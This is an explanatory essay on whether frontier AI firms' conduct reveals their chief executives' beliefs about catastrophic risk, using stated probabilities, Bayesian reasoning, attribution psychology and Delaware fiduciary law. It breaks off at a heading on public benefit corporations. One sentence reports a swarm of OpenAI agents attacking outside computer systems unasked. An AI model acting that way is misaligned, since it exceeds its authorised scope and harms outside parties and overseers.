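# Why a frontier AI firm's conduct may not reflect its chief executive's risk beliefs

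## Reading a chief executive's beliefs from what the company does

A frontier AI firm trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Examples include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind does the same work as a division of a much larger company. Several leaders of these firms have said publicly that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting harm on a comparable scale, yet their firms continue to build it. Observers often try to explain this by inferring the chief executive's private beliefs from the company's behaviour. How well that works depends a great deal on how free the chief executive was to change what the company did.

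### The stated odds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most discussed case. Fortune (2023) quoted his guess that things would "go really well", though he put the risk "that this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, traces a range of 10 to 25% to a 2023 podcast interview. In September 2025, an interviewer on stage in Washington asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he answered "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

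Reporters tend to interpret these words more narrowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, presents the 10 to 25 percent as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. But "go wrong" and "go really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction, so the probability he privately assigns to a catastrophe may be lower than the headline figure. Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he likens that picture to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. On that view, his 25 percent already includes a forecast of how people, Anthropic's own staff among them, will behave.

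Other leaders give fewer numbers. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. In July 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that year that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios reported both 2025 remarks.

The most recent statements followed an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026 calling for slower progress. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) collects the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote, "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward." None of these replies contains a probability, and any of them could have come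 from someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent or at 30 percent.

### The debate of September 2026

Amodei's essay came a few days into a public argument that began with Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend), took Coxon's side in a post of his own, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described what followed as an online panic, and reported that lawmakers, investors and the public were now asking why anyone would race towards a technology they think could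 destroy us.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that if careful companies did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first. He also argued that a company that builds carefully and still makes money can draw its competitors towards safer practice, which he calls a "race to the top". But he said that development had sped up, with AI now doing much of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He therefore wanted companies to slow down, though not to halt training. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

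Lifland (2026) rejects this in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. So two people who both take the danger seriously disagree about whether someone worried about it should keep building.

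Many commentators gave the less charitable answer that fear sells. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggested that frightened governments might impose regulations that rich incumbents can meet but new competitors cannot. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because investors want to hear that the technology they are funding is the most powerful in history. Samrat X and Sharma similarly allowed that the bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone anyway.

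Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI risk are not purely marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post might complicate Anthropic's coming sale of shares to the public, which marketing would normally be meant to help. An older article, Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, argues that if talk of extinction served the industry's interests, the heads of the largest technology companies should have promoted it most loudly. At the time, Musk was the only one of them who said outright that AI threatened human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. The comparison is imperfect, because those companies had large profits from existing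 products and less need to sell investors on a distant future, but it does count against the idea that everyone in the industry gains from sounding alarmed.

### Two inferences from one company

Both the sceptics and the defenders mostly inferred belief from behaviour. The most common inference is "they keep building, so they do not believe it". In a mild example, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes Amodei's number at face value but remarks that the outcome is "apparently unlikely enough" for him "to seem unconcerned", given that he still thinks AI worth investing in. The harsher version holds that the number is for show. Obsolete describes a widespread suspicion of people who warn about AI "while seemingly doing everything they can to accelerate its progress". The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity,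 It Shouldn't Exist* turns the same thought into a moral demand.

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the companies' conduct is morally impermissible, but he calls the idea that their leaders are unaware of the danger untenable. He points out that they have often talked about it, and that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This shows that they have heard of the risk, but because the evidence consists of their own statements, it will not persuade a reader who thinks those statements are insincere.

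The opposite inference, "they hold back, so they must be afraid", usually appears in a softer form, as a judgement that somebody is serious. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and meant to use the time to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage to the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that "This isn't just a delay" and pointed to "multiple other costly actions", among them moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That the actions were "costly" matters because people do not usually make sacrifices to guard against things they think will not happen. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*,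 had made a similar point in September, contrasting Musk's three words of agreement, which required no sacrifice, with an essay that was "costing Dario Amodei everything".

Yet the same November essay left Häggström close to speechless. In it, Amodei had offered, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalled comparing Amodei's earlier proposals to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. Within three days, two readers had drawn opposite conclusions from Anthropic's restraint about how committed the company was.

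### The argument as premises

Written out in full, the first inference looks like this:

1. The company did X (for instance, it trained a more powerful model).
2. The chief executive could have had it do otherwise.
3. A chief executive with a high credence in catastrophe would have had it do otherwise.
4. So this chief executive's credence is low.

Letting X be a delay and swapping "high" and "low" gives the second inference. If the first three lines hold without exception, the fourth follows. In practice they hold only to a degree, so the conclusion can be no firmer than the weakest of them.

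The first line is usually a matter of public record. The third depends on the leader's values and on what stopping would achieve. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent might still carry on if they think a rival would otherwise take the lead.

Premise 2, which the following sections test, gets much less attention than it should. A chief executive works under constraints, but critics and defenders alike tend to write as though the chief executive fully controlled the company. A constraint is anything that removes an option or makes it harder to take, whatever the person believes. The law imposes duties, directors can overrule, investors and suppliers hold contracts, staff can leave, and competitors keep advancing. If a constraint binds, meaning that it settles the act regardless of belief, premise 2 is false and the act is not evidence of what the person believes. The inference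 regains some of its force when the constraint is slack, because the leader could have chosen differently and accepted the consequences. A serious objection to any defence built on constraints is that leaders choose many of their own when they decide whose money to take and what to promise in return.

Häggström's 2025 paper shows how easily the premises can be confused with one another. He offers four reasons why leaders who know the risk keep going: someone else will if they don't, it is important for humanity that their company gets there first, they can handle it, and they face short-term company and market incentives. Only the last has much to do with whether the leader was free to act otherwise. A leader who gives the third reason, and is confident of solving alignment in time, has to that extent a lower credence in catastrophe, so inferring this from the company's conduct would be correct.

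### Who decides what a company does

Assessing Premise 2 requires knowing who decides what in a company. The chief executive is the most senior manager, who sets plans, appoints the other executives and directs the daily work. The board is a small group of directors who hire and can dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Stockholders own the company's shares but do not run it. They ordinarily elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger. A controlling holder is a person or body with enough votes to decide the election of directors alone, and so in effect to choose the board.

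One person can occupy several of these positions. Nobody inside the company can dismiss a founder who is chief executive, director and controlling holder, while directors who disagree about nearly everything may be able to dismiss a hired chief executive with few shares. Anthropic's share classes divide the votes in their own way. Job titles alone are therefore little help in assessing premise 2, and company announcements often help even less. Amodei wrote "We recently decided" about the training delay, which could mean that he ordered it, that the board demanded it, or that the safety staff argued for it and prevailed.

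### Credence, statement and conduct

People in this debate often conflate a chief executive's beliefs about risk with their public statements and with the company's conduct, which includes how it trains, releases, delays, hires, contracts, lobbies and files documents. Outsiders can observe the statements and the conduct but not the beliefs, and both the statements and the conduct have causes besides belief.

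Altman's public statements about AI risk have changed considerably. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Obsolete attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew, but allows that his opinion may really have changed. Amodei's emphasis has shifted too. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how well things could go, partly in answer to his reputation as a "doomer". By September 2026 he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. His stated odds changed much less over those years than his tone did, so if those odds are sincere, his tone is a poor guide to them.

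A company's own documents are even less direct evidence of what any one person believes. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Nolan reports, acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". This language may not reflect Amodei's 25 percent estimate. Many people contribute to a prospectus, and companies have good reason to disclose a risk that investors might later complain they never heard about, so a chief executive who thought the danger negligible could have signed the same document.

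Little evidence about private belief comes from outside these two channels. Obsolete asked an employee at one of the leading firms whether the major founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee, who claimed to have discussed it at length in private with nearly everyone relevant, answered, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This is the word of one anonymous employee who had colleagues to protect, and "usually" allows for exceptions.

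## How much a constrained act can reveal about belief

Premise 2, that the chief executive could have had the company do otherwise, is rarely clearly true or false. Someone who watches a company train a new model on schedule will usually think there is some chance that any chief executive would have had to go ahead, and some chance that this one could have refused. How much the training should change their estimate of the chief executive's credence depends on those chances, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

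The likelihood ratio measures how much an act reveals about a leader's belief. It is the probability of the act if the leader holds one belief, divided by its probability if the leader holds the other. An act that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and carries no information. By Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get their new odds. If they start from even odds, an act with a ratio of 3 in favour of low credence in the risk brings them to 3 to 1, or a 75 percent probability that the leader's credence is low.

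### An illustrative chief executive

The numbers in this example are made up to show the mechanism. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a chief executive's credence in catastrophe is high or low. If free to choose, a high-credence leader would train the next model on schedule with probability 0.3, and a low-credence leader with probability 0.95. The 0.3 is well above zero because some people who expect serious danger would still go ahead, for reasons like those Häggström lists. The 0.95 is below 1 because companies sometimes postpone things for routine reasons.

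Suppose a chief executive with complete freedom would train on schedule with probability 0.95 if their credence in the risk were low, and 0.3 if it were high. If the company does train on schedule, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.3, or about 3.2 in favour of low credence, and the probability of high credence falls from 50 to 24 percent. This is decent evidence, but about one such leader in four would still be worried. "They keep building, so they do not believe it" is therefore an overstatement even when the leader has complete freedom.

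Now suppose that constraints force the company to train on schedule 80 percent of the time, whatever the leader believes. If *c* is that share and *p* is the probability that the leader would train when free to choose, the overall probability of training is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. For the high-credence leader this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and for the low-credence leader it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99. The ratio drops to 1.15, and the probability of "high" falls only to about 46 percent. Training now provides much less evidence about the leader's belief, even though the leader still decides freely one time in five.

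The 80 percent can also describe the observer's uncertainty about a single case. An observer who then learned that the constraint had been slack should lower their estimate to 24 percent, and one who learned that it had been binding should return to 50 percent. Learning how tightly a company's constraints bind can therefore matter more than watching it train another model.

The result also depends on Premise 3, the claim that a worried leader would have acted differently. If an unconstrained leader with high credence would train with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, observing training lowers the probability that the leader has high credence only to 39 percent without constraints and 48 percent with them.

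### Delays and long records

When free to choose, the high-credence leader delays with probability 0.7 and the low-credence leader with probability 0.05, a ratio of 14 to 1. If every constraint pushes towards training, a delay can happen only when the leader is free, so both probabilities fall by the same factor, to 0.14 and 0.01. Delays become rarer but remain just as informative, because the ratio is still 14 to 1. An observer who sees one should raise the probability that the leader has high credence from 50 to 93 percent.

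This stops being true once something other than the leader's judgement can cause a delay, such as a chip shortage, a regulator's order or a security breach. Suppose constraints force training 70 percent of the time and force a delay 10 percent of the time, and the leader is free to choose in the remaining 20 percent. A delay then has probability 0.24 under high credence and 0.11 under low, and the ratio falls to about 2.2. A one-in-ten chance of a forced delay lowers the ratio this much because low-credence leaders almost never delay by choice, so nearly all of their delays are forced. Any conclusions drawn from Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 therefore depend on what else could have caused it.

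Critics often rely on a company's whole record, since training many models looks more damning than training one. But if a single constraint either binds throughout or never binds, ten scheduled trainings are roughly as informative as one. The probability of all ten is then about 0.80 for the high-credence leader and 0.92 for the low-credence one, a ratio of about 1.15. Treating the trainings as independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.15, would give a combined ratio of about 4.1 and lower the probability of "high" to 20 percent. That calculation assumes the constraint varies at random from one model to the next, which a founding charter or a controlling stockholder does not.

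A long record without delays is some evidence that the constraint binds. Even an unworried leader who was free to delay would complete ten training runs without a delay only 60 percent of the time, so ten such runs raise the probability that the constraint binds from 80 to 93 percent. If the leader were known to have been free every time, the same record would favour low credence by about 100,000 to 1. Real companies fall between these cases, because some pressures last for years and others, such as a round of fundraising, pass in months.

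| Illustrative case | Probability if credence is high | Probability if credence is low | Ratio | "High" afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, free hand | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.2 for low | 24% |
| Trains, constraints force training 80% of the time | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.15 for low | 46% |
| Delays, free hand | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 for high | 93% |
| Delays, constraints force training 80% of the time | 0.14 | 0.01 | 14 for high | 93% |
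| Delays, constraints force training 70% and delay 10% of the time | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.2 for high | 69% |
| Trains ten times, one lasting constraint (80%) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.15 for low | 47% |

### Pooling

In signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies how choices reveal private knowledge, people with different private information "pool" when they all act alike and "separate" when they act differently. An employer can learn something about ability from a hard degree if only able people finish it, but not if everyone does. Likewise, if a company would train on schedule in every circumstance, training on schedule reveals nothing about its leader's risk beliefs, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

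Pooling can occur even when leaders could act otherwise. Worried and unworried leaders may both consider what they would lose by delaying and decide to go ahead. An outside observer then sees the same act from both and cannot tell them apart.

Complete pooling also makes a delay hard to interpret. If neither kind of leader ever delays, the ratio for a delay is zero divided by zero, and an observer who sees a delay must guess which kind would be more likely to delay anyway. The example's 14 to 1 ratio is possible only because the constraints leave leaders some freedom.

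Many constraints vary in strength, and a leader who cares enough can act against them, whereas the example treats a constraint as either on or off. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, describe a model that suits such constraints better. They ask what an onlooker should conclude about the generosity of a visitor who puts money in a free museum's donation jar. In their model, the pressure of the situation and the visitor's generosity add together to set the log-odds of a donation (the logarithm of the probability of donating divided by the probability of not donating).

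If a visitor gives money under no pressure either way, the onlooker should estimate the visitor's generosity at 0.39, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The estimate falls to 0.08 if a guide has just pleaded that the museum may close, and rises to 0.75 if the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway. An act reveals more about a person when it is done against pressure than when it is done freely, and almost nothing when nearly everyone would do the same in that situation.

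The same model can be applied to the illustrative chief executive. Pressure towards training as strong as the guide's plea (3 on the log-odds scale) raises the high-credence leader's probability of training from 0.3 to about 0.90 and the low-credence leader's from 0.95 to about 0.997. Training on schedule then has a ratio of about 1.1, much as before, but the ratio for a delay rises from 14 to about 40. Under both models, training under pressure is weak evidence, but they differ in how much pressure strengthens a delay as evidence. The switch model seems to fit a board that can overrule the chief executive better, while the price model seems to better fit investors who would be angry but could not stop anything.

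### The discounting principle and the Castro essays

Psychologists have studied the informal version of this reasoning since the 1960s. The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that the role people give to one cause "is discounted if other plausible causes are present". Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, explain this discounting principle with a balloon. A balloon that rises on a still day probably contains helium, but on a windy day the wind may have lifted it, so an observer should be less sure what is inside. They define correspondence bias as inferring a person's lasting character or opinions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain.

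The classic evidence comes from three experiments at Duke University. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer to an exam question. Each essay either defended or attacked Castro. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others learned that the question had assigned it. Everyone then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly anti-Castro) to 70 (strongly pro-Castro).

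When readers thought the writers had chosen their sides freely, they rated the writer of the pro-Castro essay at 59.6 and the writer of the anti-Castro essay at 17.4. When they thought the question had dictated the side, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers made some allowance for the assignment, which narrowed the gap from 42 points to 21. But if the assignment fully explained the essays, there should have been no gap.

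Some readers in the first experiment may have missed the instructions or found the exam story implausible, so the second, with 97 students, presented the essay as a speech for a college debate, where people routinely argue for things they do not believe. The gap was 35 points when the debater had chosen the side and 18 when the team's adviser had chosen it. Some readers first had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference. Readers had noticed the constraint, since those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

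In the third experiment, 121 students listened to tape recordings of a Northern or Southern speaker arguing for or against racial segregation, and heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The speech again affected their estimates of the speaker's own view, even when the speaker had no choice of side. On a scale from 15 to 105, assigning the side reduced the gap between estimates for the two speeches from 52 points to 30 for the Northern speaker and to 25 for the Southern one.

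Readers disagreed most about the writers who had been told to defend Castro, who expressed an unpopular opinion but had a strong excuse for doing so. In the second experiment, readers who had not written a speech themselves seemed to rely on their own views when judging the writer. Their opinions of Castro correlated at 0.93 with the opinions they attributed to the writer. This figure deserves little weight, because there were only seven of these readers and the correlation disappeared among those who had first written a speech. But something similar could plausibly happen with AI companies, where the conduct is ambiguous and most commentators already have strong feelings about the technology.

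Jones and Harris also tested balanced essays. When a writer had been told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced essay, readers rated the writer as modestly more pro-Castro (about 40) than one who had been told to defend him and did the same (33). Readers thus treated half-hearted compliance as evidence of the opposite opinion. A corporate counterpart is a leader who goes along with a decision but is visibly reluctant.

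### Whether the readers made a mistake

The finding has held up well. Gilbert and Malone count dozens of careful replications and extensions within a decade, and Walker and colleagues quote Jones's later description of the bias as "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology". In *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018) cite earlier work that found the bias in a majority of American adults, and they present a questionnaire that measures how prone a person is to it. People's scores predicted how well they allowed for a job's difficulty when judging someone's performance and separated a fund's results from the market's when investing. Judging a chief executive by what the company does is a similar task.

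Researchers dispute whether the readers reasoned badly. Jones and Harris themselves pointed out that their "no choice" writers kept some freedom. The writers could have refused the assignment, and nobody told them which arguments to use or how enthusiastically to make them. Jones and Harris would have expected the effect to vanish if the writers had merely read out a prepared text under strong compulsion.

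Walker and colleagues go much further, arguing that the charge of bias wrongly assumes an instruction settles what people do, when it only makes some acts more likely. They cite an experiment in which fewer than 70 percent of students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial university policy. If the people who disagree most tend to refuse, a completed essay is evidence of at least mild agreement. The researchers calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude if a person with no leaning either way would comply 88 percent of the time. Like the Duke students, this reasoner would still infer something about a writer's belief from an assigned essay, but less than from a freely chosen one. The inference would almost disappear only if compliance exceeded 98 percent.

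*Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts* (Forsyth, 2004) measured the likelihood ratios that readers use. The study asked 221 students how common various opinions about seatbelts were, then showed them an essay for or against seatbelts. An assigned essay in favour barely changed what the students thought of its author, since they already expected most students to favour seatbelts. An assigned essay against seatbelts raised their average estimate of the probability that its author opposed them from 26 to 54 percent. Those averages imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, so the students treated the assigned essay as evidence about as strong as the illustrative leader's free decision to train.

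That seems too much for an act that the reader knows somebody else ordered. But the students who were told that the side had been assigned still rated the author's choice at 3.3 on a nine-point scale, well below the 6.3 that other readers gave to authors with a free choice, but somewhat above no choice at all. Because they thought the author had some choice, it was reasonable for them to revise their estimate, whether or not they should have thought so.

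Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, asks when an assigned essay would reveal nothing about its writer's opinion. This happens only if whoever assigned the sides ignored the writers' opinions and the pressure to comply was equally strong whatever a writer believed. Among 246 readers of essays on the death penalty, those who thought the author had some say in the assignment drew stronger conclusions about the author's views, as they should have. Jennings concludes that readers may reason consistently from their assumptions and still be wrong. When researchers have compared readers' guesses with the beliefs that constrained writers reported, the guesses have been too close to the essay's position, probably because readers underestimated the pressure to comply.

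Both requirements matter for chief executives, and the illustrative example assumed that both were met. But boards do not appoint leaders at random, and leaders have some say in which constraints they accept. Pressure also does not work equally well on everyone, because a frightened leader would presumably resist harder. Suppose constraints force an unworried leader to train 80 percent of the time but a worried one only 60 percent of the time. Training on schedule then lowers the probability of "high" to 42 percent, compared with 46 percent in the original example. So scheduled training is slight evidence of low credence even when an observer knows that the chief executive is under heavy pressure.

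Outsiders are probably worse placed to allow for constraints than the students at Duke, who were told plainly about the assignment. Gilbert and Malone list unawareness of the situation as one of four causes of correspondence bias, and news reports of a new model seldom mention the company's stockholder agreements. Scopelliti and colleagues found that making information about the situation easier to process improved the judgements of the people most prone to the bias, which suggests that spelling out the constraints could help here too.

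### Discounting too far

An observer can also give constraints too much weight. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff gave people one-sentence descriptions of 24 everyday events, each with two facts that might explain it. In one, Susan gives $25 to cancer research, and the two facts are that someone close to her has recently died of cancer and that she often gives to charity. Mentioning a second possible reason did not make people think the first was any less likely to have played a part. But when they learned that one reason definitely had contributed, they judged the other less likely in 44 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points.

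The two researchers suggest that people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, and then ignore or dismiss the rest. This can be sensible when two causes together would have produced a bigger effect. For example, if Susan were both grieving and habitually generous, she might have given more than $25. But often both causes apply. The tendency weakened in a further experiment when participants had more reason to be accurate and could see their own two answers side by side.

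A defender of an AI company can make the same mistake by learning that investors wanted the next model on time, looking no further, and treating the chief executive's beliefs as irrelevant. The chief executive may also have thought the model was safe. Walker and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist George Quattrone in which people knew a writer's opinions and had to judge the pressure the writer was under. Participants attributed too much to the situation, the reverse of the Castro result. *Blame the Player and the Game* used a bucket-tossing task to vary the strength of the person and of the situation separately, and found that people gave credit to each in roughly symmetrical ways. These results fit poorly with the idea that people always blame the person, so a warning about correspondence bias should not be treated as a general reason to blame the circumstances.

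The worst form of over-discounting treats weak evidence for one view as evidence for the opposite view. In *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) distinguish two ways that learning of a second cause can reduce belief in the first. Belief may fall back to its level before the event, which they call explaining away, or it may fall below that level, which they call discounting. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that a leader has high credence in the risk. They see a model trained on schedule, assume the leader had a free hand, and lower their estimate to 24 percent. They then learn about the constraints and correct it to 46 percent. This feels like discovering that the leader is worried after all, but they have only withdrawn most of an inference that was too strong, and their estimate is still below the original 50 percent.

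If both kinds of leader are equally likely to face constraints, and those constraints push both equally hard, then training on schedule cannot be evidence of high credence, however strong the pressure. Pressure can at most bring the likelihood ratio to 1. A defender who says "the board would have insisted anyway" has given a reason to ignore the training run, and still needs separate evidence that the chief executive is afraid.

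There is an exception when the constraint depends on what the leader believes. Suppose investors demand unusually strict delivery terms only from chief executives they suspect would slow down. An observer who sees those terms can infer that investors have this suspicion about the leader, and could reasonably conclude that the leader more likely than not thinks the risk is high. The evidence comes from the contract, and the training run adds nothing to it.

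## What fiduciary duty requires and what it permits

Delaware corporate law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, leaves company leaders much more freedom than people who defend AI chief executives often assume. These defenders argue that a chief executive has a legal duty to make money for stockholders, so even one who fears a catastrophe has to press on. If that were right, premise 2 would fail for every frontier company, and no training run would be evidence of its leader's beliefs.

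### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

A fiduciary must act for another's benefit. Directors of a Delaware corporation are fiduciaries for the corporation and its stockholders. Their duty of care is to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide. Their duty of loyalty is to act in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own or anyone else's. Officers, including the chief executive, owe the same duties.

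Courts enforce these duties more lightly than their wording suggests. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a ruling of Delaware's specialist business court, Laster (2024) distinguishes what directors ought to do from the test a judge applies when someone sues them. For most decisions, that test is the business judgment rule. A judge will not overturn a decision that directors could rationally have thought good for the company, as long as they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflicting interest. Judges are stricter when a board resists a takeover or sells the company, and strictest when directors or a controlling shareholder stand on both sides of a deal.

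Choosing when to train or release a model is an ordinary business decision. A stockholder who sued over a six-week delay would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted, acting in bad faith or irrational. That would be very hard if the directors had listened to the company's safety staff.

An older case that Laster discusses shows how much discretion directors have. A board was about to sell a business for roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy out retired executives at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for everyone else. Two of the retirees sued and lost. Laster adds that the directors could also lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that treating retirees well would make current employees work harder and stay longer. The business judgment rule would have protected either choice, so the directors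 could not have said that their duty required the one they made.

### The craigslist case

The strongest authority for the opposite view is *eBay v. Newmark*, which a Delaware court decided in 2010. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that ran most classified ads for free, and eBay owned 28.4 percent of it. After eBay began competing with craigslist, the two men adopted a "rights plan", or poison pill, that in effect stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. They told the court that they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture from whoever might gain control after they died.

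Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He wrote that the directors of a for-profit corporation must try to make it more valuable to the people who own its stock, and that the "Inc." in its name "has to mean at least that". According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators took the ruling as decisive confirmation that maximising stockholders' wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company.

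Chandler's ruling did not require craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he noted that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve its culture for as long as they held a majority. He reviewed their poison pill under one of the stricter tests because directors can use such a pill to entrench themselves. He also wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court "will not question rational judgments" about how higher pay, charitable gifts or a particular corporate culture might eventually benefit stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they made no serious attempt to show such a benefit. Chandler also found that their real motive for adopting the pill was to punish eBay for competing.

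An AI company's directors can easily give a commercial reason for caution. An accident with a new model might bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so a board that delays the model to make it safer can honestly say that the delay protects the company's value. In an ordinary corporation with outside investors, the board could not safely announce that it was sacrificing that value and expected nothing in return. The law therefore restricts the reasons leaders give more than it restricts what they do. A chief executive who privately fears extinction may well explain a delay in terms of customers and reputation on the advice of the company's lawyers, so a commercial explanation is poor evidence that the worry is only commercial.

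Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to get stockholders the best price available once the board decides to sell the company for cash. In the 1986 *Revlon* case, which Laster reviews, directors breached their duty by favouring a bidder who had promised to protect the company's noteholders. By the same reasoning, a board selling an AI company could not accept a lower cash offer on the grounds that the buyer seemed more careful. But companies rarely face that choice, and it has little to do with the pace of training.

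### Harm that stockholders suffer elsewhere

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors, arguing that a duty to stockholders includes a duty not to wreck the rest of the economy. He reasoned that most stockholders of a large company also own shares in hundreds of others, and that all of them live in the world its products affect.

Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and McRitchie argued that their returns depended mainly on the economy as a whole. He alleged that Meta raised its own profits at the economy's expense. His evidence included internal research linking Instagram to mental health problems in teenagers. He also pointed out that Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021, compared with the $5 billion in safety spending that its board had cited.

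Laster had to assume that the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and dismissed the case anyway. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. They need not consider the interests those stockholders have as employees, customers, creditors or owners of other shares, unless doing so would help the company. Laster acknowledged that a factory can therefore profit from pollution if no other law makes it pay for the damage.

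If a board considers only the company's value, human extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, because the shares are worth nothing either way. Suppose a training run has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and a 90 percent chance of doubling the company's value. The shares gain 80 percent on average, and the board's duty to stockholders gives it no more reason to refuse the run than a 10 percent risk of bankruptcy would.

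Fiduciary duty therefore does little to make a company careful, but it doesn't forbid care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that although no court will make a board avoid harming outsiders, a board may choose to, even at some cost in profit. The essay calls Laster's emphasis on the single company overstated, since boards already accommodate diversified investors in many ways, such as adopting standard governance rules they privately think unsuitable for their own firm. This is one scholar's interpretation, but it fits the retirees' case and Chandler's remarks about culture.

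Neither judge would let a company profit by breaking the law. Laster concluded that corporate law is the wrong tool for controlling harm to outsiders and left that job to regulation, which directors must obey even when breaking it would be profitable. If Congress ordered a pause in training, fiduciary duty would require AI companies to comply. Laster also noted that founders who want broader duties can write them into the company's charter.

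### Public benefit corporations

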